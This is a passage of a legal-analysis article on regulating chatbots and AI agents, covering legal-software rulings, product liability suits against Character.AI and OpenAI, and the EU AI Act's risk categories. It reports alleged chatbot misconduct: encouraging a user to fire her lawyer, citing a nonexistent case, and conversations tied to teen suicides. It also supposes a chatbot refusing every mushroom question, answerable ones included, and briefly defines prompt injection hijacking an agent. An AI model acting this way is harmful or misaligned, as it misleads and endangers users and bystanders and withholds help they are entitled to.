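Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

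A legislature can't tell from this evidence whether chatbots do more good than harm overall. The trials measured average symptoms in a few hundred people, far too few to detect a rare but severe harm, and the crisis studies did not count anyone who got better. The answer also depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Someone who would otherwise see a therapist may be worse off using a chatbot, but someone facing a six-month wait may not be.

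### Software as a lawyer

Courts have faced similar questions about legal software since the 1990s. Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including wills and leases. The program asked the user questions and used the answers to assemble a document. A Texas committee that polices the unlicensed practice of law sued to stop Parsons from selling it.

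In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a federal judge in Dallas ruled for the committee. The reasoning was largely function-based:

1. Texas law defined the practice of law to include services that require legal skill, such as preparing a will. It did not require a personal relationship between the lawyer and the client.
2. A book of blank forms leaves the choices to the reader. This program selected forms and adapted their text to the user's answers, which made it something like a "cyber-lawyer".
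3. The packaging promised to tailor documents to the user's situation, which encouraged people to rely on them. A disclaimer that the program could not give advice for a user's exact situation did not change the result.
4. The free-speech defence failed, because the ban was aimed at unlicensed legal services and not at particular ideas.

The judge banned sales of the program in Texas. Within months the state legislature changed the definition of the practice of law to exclude selling software, websites or similar products that "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, then set the ban aside.

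Texas had replaced a function-based ruling with a form-based exemption, so the program could go back on sale once it carried the right notice, with no change to its questions, documents or error rate.

There was a decent case for doing so. Many people cannot afford a lawyer for a simple will, and a buyer who has read a plain warning can decide whether to take the risk. But legal mistakes often hurt people other than the buyer. If the program produces an invalid will, no one finds out until the buyer who saw the notice has died, and the disappointed heirs may never have seen it.

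#### A lesser category for document preparers

*In re Reynoso* (2007) shows another way to classify legal software. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The site described itself as an expert system that knew the law, and it offered tips on loopholes. It used his answers to fill in the official forms, choose which property he could keep from his creditors, and supply the legal citations.

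The Ninth Circuit held that the company behind the site was a "bankruptcy petition preparer", a category in federal law for non-lawyers who are paid to prepare bankruptcy documents. The judges rejected the company's argument that customers prepared their own papers with its software, because customers supplied facts and the software turned them into a finished filing. Petition preparers do not need a law licence, but they must identify themselves on the documents, follow rules on fees, and not give legal advice.

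The judges also found that the company had practised law without a licence. They stressed its claims of expertise and its personalised help, and were careful not to condemn every program that fills in forms. A more modest website doing some of the same work might have been lawful as a document preparer. That category gives regulators an option between a full licence and no regulation, which most of the therapy laws lack.

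#### DoNotPay and Nippon Life

DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

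The FTC's case was about deception, so it worked much like a title rule. The order did not require DoNotPay to stop drafting legal letters. The FTC would have had a much weaker case against a company that offered the same letters and described them honestly, even if the letters were bad.

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, claiming that OpenAI had practised law without a licence through ChatGPT, a general chatbot. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer showed ChatGPT a message from her lawyer, dismissed the lawyer after ChatGPT encouraged her doubts, and tried to reopen the case. The complaint alleged that she then used ChatGPT to draft many filings, at least one of which cited a case that did not exist. Nippon Life asked for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.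 OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the woman represented herself, as anyone may, and that ChatGPT was her tool. Its usage policy also bars people from using its services for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. But Nippon Life, the opposing party, never used ChatGPT in the dispute and had no chance to heed a disclaimer. An on-screen disclaimer protects only the user, though practice rules can be meant to protect courts and opponents as well as clients.

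#### Free speech

Developers may challenge these practice rules under the First Amendment, since therapy and legal advice consist largely of words. Such challenges have had mixed results so far. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a non-profit wanted volunteers without law licences to advise people sued over debts. The Second Circuit set aside an order protecting the volunteers because it considered New York's licensing rule content-neutral and therefore subject to a less demanding test.

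In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court treated Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as a restriction on speech when applied to a counsellor who only talks with clients. The Illinois and Nevada laws are easier to defend because they impose a general licensing requirement, whereas Colorado's ban singled out one viewpoint. They would be easier still to defend if they covered only sustained, personal treatment, a limit close to the one Justice White drew for investment advice in *Lowe*.

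### Whether therapy law is following Texas

Illinois and Nevada included an exception for products that do not "purport" to offer care in the same statutes as their bans, so companies did not have to lose a case first. Tennessee regulates only what companies claim about their products. California's governor signed a rule on professional titles, then vetoed one on practice the next year. Such laws encourage the kind of rewording Earkick made when it changed "counselor" to "self care".

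The Illinois exception gives companies less protection than the Texas one. Texas named software and websites and told sellers exactly what notice to print. Illinois refers to self-help materials and does not mention chatbots, so a company that relies on the exception is taking a risk. Slingshot evidently thought the risk was too high for Ash.

A disclaimer is also less likely to protect users in therapy than in legal advice. Someone making a will can read the notice and ask a lawyer to check the document before signing it. A statement that the chatbot is not a therapist is of little use to a person in a suicidal crisis, and no one may review the conversation before that person comes to harm.

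The companion laws partly deal with this. Under SB 243, the running example's companion would need a crisis protocol even if its maker advertised it only as "a friend for stressful days", and the plain chatbot probably would too. But these laws regulate notices and emergencies, and do not address whether the exercises help with depression. Of the laws described here, only Utah's law rewards a company for testing its product before release, and a company can forgo this reward if it is willing to defend itself without it.

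The current mix of form-based and function-based tests is hardest on specialised products. A company that builds a therapy chatbot, employs clinicians and tests the product in trials creates plenty of evidence that it is offering therapy. The developer of a general chatbot can avoid creating most of that evidence by skipping those steps. A person in Illinois who finds Ash blocked can ask ChatGPT for the same breathing exercise.

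## Product liability: whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies after someone is hurt, whereas most of the duties described so far apply beforehand. If the companion in the running example contributes to a user's death, the family can sue its maker, and what they must prove depends partly on whether the companion is a product, a service or a set of ideas.

Strict liability, which makes a seller pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, generally applies to products but not to services. A publisher of mistaken ideas is often not liable at all. Under strict liability, a disclaimer generally does not defeat a personal injury claim, and in many states an injured bystander can also sue.

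Whether a chatbot is a product matters less when the complaint is about its design. Many US courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and proving that is much like proving negligence. The classification can still matter. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

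### Mushrooms and flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, which had neither written nor edited it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), with Judge Sneed writing the opinion.

Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. He recognised the usual reasons for strict liability, that manufacturers are best placed to bear the cost of accidents and that injured people struggle to prove fault. But he thought that applying it to words would deter people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs proposed limiting the rule to instructions for dangerous activities, but he replied that nobody could draw that line. Their negligence claim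 also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

The plaintiffs' better argument was that courts had already treated flight charts as products. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co* describes a crash on the approach to Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, although one covered five times the distance of the other. *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985) involved a plane that crashed on a snowy night in upstate New York and a chart that omitted the highest ground near the runway.

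Sneed compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. He added that software might be treated like the compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

A chatbot can resemble either the encyclopedia or an instrument. Suppose a user photographs a mushroom and the chatbot replies that it is safe to eat. The encyclopedia could have contained the same sentence, but the user is relying on the chatbot as an instrument to assess one particular mushroom. The developer also has a weaker claim to Putnam's protection, since it trained the model that composed the answer. Sneed's worry about silencing people still applies, because a developer facing strict liability might make its chatbot refuse every question about mushrooms, including those it would have answered correctly.

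### One feature at a time

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) used a more detailed method in a case brought on behalf of children against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The companies argued that their platforms were services, while the plaintiffs argued that the platforms were products, partly because the companies employed "product managers". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both "all or nothing" positions and wrote that a label can be a factor but is "hollow" on its own.

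She started from the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law. It defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can also be products if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way, but services cannot. The definition therefore starts with a form-based test, tangibility, but also allows a function-based one.

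The judge first removed the complaints barred by the First Amendment or by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for publishing other people's content. For each feature still at issue, she looked for a physical counterpart and considered whether the complaint was about the feature itself or about ideas users received through it.

| Feature | The judge's reasoning | Can a product claim proceed? |
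|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Medicine bottles and televisions have locks to protect children | Yes |
| No tools for limiting screen time | Physical timers and alarms do the same job | Yes |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Users do this themselves, without help from employees | Yes |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | A filter is a tool, separate from the picture it changes | Yes |
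| No labels on edited photos | A label guides the viewer without altering the photo, though this was a closer question | Yes |
| Algorithms that recommend other people's posts | Recommending posts is part of publishing them | No, because of Section 230 |

The method makes a court say exactly what went wrong, which is better than arguing about whole platforms. But its results depend on how narrowly someone describes the feature. The judge saw no useful resemblance between a social media app and a storage container, yet a screen-time limit easily resembles an alarm clock. A lawyer who describes software features narrowly enough can find a gadget that resembles almost any of them. European gambling regulators had a similar problem when they had to choose whether to assess a loot box or the football game around it.

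Courts have still rejected some product liability claims because they concerned how a tool was used rather than how it worked. In a 2025 case against TikTok, described by the law firm Benesch, the plaintiffs objected to the company's decisions about which reported videos to remove. A federal court held that this was not a product liability claim because it did not concern how the reporting tool worked.

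### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A chatbot is a harder test of the method than social media, because social media companies mostly deliver what other people write. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a mother's claims against the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Conway had to assume the allegations were true.

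Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mainly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also with one described as a licensed therapist. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

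Garcia alleged, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. Judge Conway divided her complaints in much the way Sneed had divided a book:

- Content: sexual conversations, and what characters said about suicide.
- Design: no check on users' ages, no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and characters programmed with human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm" or appearing to type.

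The judge allowed the product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas its characters expressed. She drew on a Florida case brought by someone hit by a driver whom Lyft's app had allegedly distracted. The court in that case ruled that the app was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) calls this kind of analysis "function-focused".

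The division between a chatbot's design and its words works well for the missing age check, which the company could add without changing what the chatbot says, but less well for the mannerisms, because "Uhm" is part of what the character says. The judge also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. But almost everything a chatbot says depends on its design, since its developer chose the training data and the instructions. If this kind of causation is enough, a plaintiff can turn most complaints about a chatbot's words into complaints about its design.

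#### The speech defence

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

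The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The judge asked how they were similar. Games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, but she doubted that the same was true of text from a language model. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to such a model.

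This fits awkwardly with the ruling on products. The judge excluded the app's ideas and expressions from product liability but declined to say that its output expressed anything. If the output is not speech, much of Sneed's reason for exempting words no longer applies, and a court could treat a dangerous reply as a defect like any other. If it is speech, a court might need to reconsider even some of the design claims.

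#### Google as the maker of a part

Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and had supplied the computing power the app needed. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration causes a harmful defect. Judge Conway let this claim against Google proceed. She noted that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to a model Google had described publicly.

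By that reasoning, a company that only rents its model to the companion's maker would have a better defence than one whose engineers help adapt it. The supplier could still be liable if the model was defective before anyone built an app around it.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The order is still useful to other plaintiffs, but no other judge has to follow it.

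### Raine v. OpenAI and the social media verdict

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes both strict liability and negligence claims, so the case could continue even if the court ruled that ChatGPT is not a product.

One of the parents' allegations fits the feature-by-feature method well. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, they will have evidence that a safer design was available.

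OpenAI responded that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). This defence is weaker in product liability law than in medical device law. A device maker can often avoid regulation by stating a narrow purpose, but a manufacturer generally must guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's own estimate of how many users discuss suicide with ChatGPT makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. The company could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable or that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

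*Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in the Superior Court of California. That name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. A judge coordinated twelve of these lawsuits in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

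Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Whether ChatGPT is a product could matter a great deal here, because Florida extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders and does not require a manufacturer to have known of a defect. The plaintiff would still have to link a defect in ChatGPT to a crime someone else committed.

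A March 2026 verdict suggests that plaintiffs can win even if a platform is not classified as a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The state judge in that litigation had decided in autumn 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but had let the negligence claims continue. A federal court in California classified much the same apps differently that autumn. The verdict makes this disagreement less important in practice, but a plaintiff who relies on negligence has to show that the company was careless, which may require years of litigation over its internal documents.

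### Laws that name software as a product

A legislature can avoid some of this argument by including software in the definition of a product. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 does so for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their providers (as defined in the EU's AI Act) as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

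Several of the directive's other rules suit AI:

- Harm includes medically recognised damage to a person's psychological health.
- In judging whether a product is defective, a court considers its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that safety requires.
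- A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. It can also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The preamble keeps the old distinction between things and ideas. It says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The European Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the previous directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

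If a chatbot gave the same advice, the injured person would argue that an AI system had malfunctioned, and the developer would argue that it had supplied information. National courts will have to decide, but the injured person seems to have the better argument, because a chatbot's purpose is to produce text, and a directive that covered chatbots but ignored everything they wrote would achieve little.

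US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. As introduced, the bill also covered financial and reputational injuries.

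Under this definition, plaintiffs would not have to show that a chatbot feature resembles a physical product such as a child-proof bottle. The definition would also be over-inclusive if courts applied it literally, because the bill's definition of AI covers fairly simple recommendation software. Congress also cannot settle the speech defence by statute. If a court decides that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment will limit liability for them however the bill classifies the chatbot.

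### An agent that works for months

The Second Restatement, which Florida follows, applies strict liability to products that reach the user without substantial change after the seller sells them. This describes a ladder better than an AI agent, which can keep changing while in use. After managing someone's affairs for six months, an agent may have a long memory of that person, connections to new accounts, and a different model from the one it started with. The user made some of these changes and the developer made others.

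A developer could argue that it sells a continuing service. The Third Restatement does not count professional help, such as medical and legal work, as a product, and it classes software written for a particular customer as a service. An agent that plans a person's finances does work that people used to hire a professional for, and it adapts to each user. A California court classified Uber's app as a service partly because the plaintiffs had used it to get a ride.

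The argument from customisation is fairly weak. A firm that writes software for one client assigns people to that client's problem, whereas an agent adapts to each user automatically, and millions of users may start with the same software. Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on the absence of employees from the process when she held that account deletion was more like a product than a service. An agent that works unattended for months has even less human involvement. A flaw in the agent's software can also injure many users in the same way, which is a traditional reason for making manufacturers pay.

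The feature-by-feature method would let a court accept parts of both arguments. Suppose the brokerage agent in the running example has no button to stop it mid-task. That looks like a product defect, similar to a missing emergency stop on a machine. The agent's decision to sell a particular share looks more like professional judgement.

Classifying the brokerage agent as a product, though, might not help its user much. US courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and the EU directive does not cover them either. Someone whose agent sold all their holdings on a bad day for the market could do better by arguing that the developer provided a service and owed an adviser's duties of care and loyalty.

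Agency law is another way to describe the relationship. A legal agent must follow the principal's instructions, act loyally and take care. Contracts the agent makes within its authority usually bind the principal. These rules suit long-running work better than product law does, because they were developed for people who delegate decisions and cannot watch every step.

A chatbot is hard to treat as a legal agent because an agent has to be a person, and the standard US summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Software also has no money to compensate anyone. In 2024 Air Canada suggested that it was not responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a customer, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

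A court could avoid the obstacle by treating the developer as the agent and the software as its tool. The developer would then owe the user loyalty, and could not secretly take a commission for steering the user's purchases. But agency requires agreement, at least through conduct, and many developers would deny that they had agreed to act for each user. This approach would also leave users responsible for many of the contracts made in their names. If the software were told to book a cheap hotel and reserved a non-refundable suite, the hotel might be able to hold the user to the booking, and the user would have to recover the money from the developer.

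## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and computing thresholds

The EU's product liability directive takes its definition of an AI provider from the AI Act, which uses several classification tests. The Act defines AI systems broadly by function and classifies some as "high-risk", the category with the most duties, largely according to the provider's stated purpose. Its bans on harmful practices depend partly on effects. It also uses the amount of computing used in training as a sign of which underlying models need the closest supervision.

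A provider is the company that develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a business, public body or other professional user of a system.

### The definition and the bans

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition allows for different levels of autonomy, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every part of it. The breadth of the definition does little harm, because the Act imposes few duties in connection with systems outside its narrower categories.

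Whatever category a system is in, the Act bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, in ways that seriously distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies if distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so an innocent stated purpose is not a complete defence. The European Commission says developers of agents may need to design safeguards to avoid breaking this rule.

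In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments include a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to generate such material, or one for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material. This division makes sense because a provider can control what its system can produce, while a deployer mainly controls what it asks for.

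### How a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that can read email, search the web and fill in forms, and a retailer uses it to rank job applicants. A regulator would apply Articles 6 and 25 to determine whether the agent is high-risk and who is responsible for it.

Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. An office agent is neither. The Omnibus narrowed this category by making a component's "safety function" depend on the purpose its provider sets. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient has no safety function, even if the machine is regulated.

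Article 6(2) covers systems intended for uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment area includes ranking job applicants. The software company could reply that it sells an office assistant and never mentioned recruitment.

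The European Commission rejects that reply in its draft guidelines of May 19, 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. For example, a company cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its website shows a recruiter using the agent.

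The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument for the software company, which is that users decide what a general-purpose system does, so they define its intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties. The Act's definition of intended purpose partly supports this, because it includes the "specific context" that the provider specifies. A company that specifies no context has arguably not specified recruitment. DLA Piper reads the draft as creating a presumption against such companies, and thinks it "may set a high bar" for those that advertise their products for human resources or legal research.

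The draft's approach seems sensible as policy, because otherwise a provider could reduce its duties by describing its product less precisely. The 2026 US interpretation on crypto assets has this weakness because vague promises probably do not create an investment contract. The drawback of the draft's approach is that it covers too much. A general chatbot that people use mostly for recipes could be high-risk because its maker never told employers not to use it. Only the European Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

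The draft has more than 130 pages of examples, which suggest that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk category broadly (WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026)). The election examples are narrower. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that they exclude recommendation systems that show political posts among other content, even though such systems can influence opinions in practice. They also exclude a general-purpose system with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. A provider may therefore be able to exclude a use through its chatbot's behavior as well as its documentation.

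#### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk category if it does not pose a significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) allows this where the system:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- looks for patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews its findings;
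- does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an application.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. An agent that only schedules interviews could probably use the first exception. An agent that ranks applicants is profiling them, so it remains high-risk. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before releasing the system.

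These exceptions are mostly function-based, and a general-purpose agent fits them poorly because the same agent might schedule interviews one day and rank candidates the next. Adding a button for a recruiter to approve each rejection would not help it qualify. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems under the draft and does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

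#### Who counts as the provider

Now suppose that the software company has consistently excluded recruitment, so its agent is not high-risk when it reaches the retailer. Under Article 25, another business takes on a provider's duties if it:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
3. changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

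If the retailer sets the agent up to rank applicants, the retailer probably becomes the provider under the third condition. It would then need to manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and assess whether the system complies with the Act. It is less clear whether a manager who types one request to compare two CVs has changed the agent's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

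The original provider must normally help the new one. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the amended Act this includes supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore keep the software company out of the high-risk category and free it from helping the retailer. This is fair to a company whose customer ignored its instructions, but worse for job applicants, because the business legally responsible for the system may be unable to inspect it.

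#### The four offerings

| Offering in the running example | Is it likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Yes, under the draft guidelines, unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses |
| Money coach | Probably not if it only helps customers budget, but yes if it assesses their creditworthiness for lenders |
| Brokerage agent | Probably not, because trading shares is not a listed use |
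| Companion | Yes if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if it infers emotions from a user's voice or face |

The plain chatbot could therefore have more duties than an agent that can sell a customer's savings. The list is under-inclusive if the aim is to protect people from serious financial loss, but other laws may apply. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's separate rules on investment services cover a finance agent that gives investment advice.

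### What applies now

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left most of the Act's timetable alone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with AI |
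| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual material, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028, postponed from August 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

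The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the retailer's recruitment agent, although data protection law already limits fully automated decisions about people. A provider that lawfully sold a type of system before a cut-off date can keep selling it even after that date without meeting the new requirements, until the design changes significantly. Developers of agents often replace the underlying model, and they will have to decide whether each replacement is a significant change.

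### Do agents need their own rules?

Scholars mostly agree that the Act covers agents. They disagree about whether its duties suit them.

Nannini and colleagues come closest to the Commission's view that the existing definitions are sufficient. They regard the absence of an "agent" category as deliberate, because a functional definition does not need rewriting whenever designs change. They want providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's actions, data and connected systems. For example, the main requirement for a customer service agent is to disclose that it is AI, but the agent may become high-risk if its work feeds into credit decisions.

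The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after changes the provider planned for. An agent that builds up memories and adjusts its behaviour might undergo a substantial modification without anyone noticing. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act. They accept the Act's categories even though some products in them could not lawfully be sold once the duties apply.

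In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) also want regulators to treat agents as AI systems, but with distinct obligations. They are most concerned about orchestration, in which software divides a job among several agents and passes results between them. Agents that work acceptably on their own may interact in ways nobody intended.

Hacker and Holweg also find the boundary between a model and a system unclear. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. They class this technique as part of the system, although it works closely with the model. The distinction affects supervision, because the EU's AI Office oversees models while national authorities generally oversee systems.

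Gardhouse and colleagues, the most critical, argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries at release, fairly stable risks and a neat division of roles, and that agents undermine all three assumptions. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate. Accuracy is easy to measure for image recognition, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to measure it against. This is a real difficulty, but it also arises with a simple scoring program that allocates housing.

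Commentators also disagree more specifically about security. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* objects that the attacks named in the Act do not include prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page take control of an agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's cybersecurity requirement must, by its own logic, extend to limits on what an agent's tools can do. Their reading seems better, because the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs, which describes prompt injection well. But the brokerage agent is probably not high-risk, so the requirement would not protect its customers. For them, the gap is in Annex III's list of high-risk uses.

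### Counting operations

A general-purpose model on its own has no particular purpose, so the Act cannot classify it by intended purpose and uses two tiers instead. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that these providers should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

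The legal criterion for systemic risk is capability, judged against the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a typical large language model, engineers estimate the total for the main stage of training as follows:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

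Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens would take about 1.08 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. Later training adds to the total.

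This threshold is a form-based proxy for a function-based criterion, since it measures how a company made a model rather than what the model can do. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission but can argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold the same way, based on evidence such as the model's test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

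California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU law, SB 53 does not let officials classify a capable model below the threshold as a frontier model.

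#### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high. The total also includes later training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

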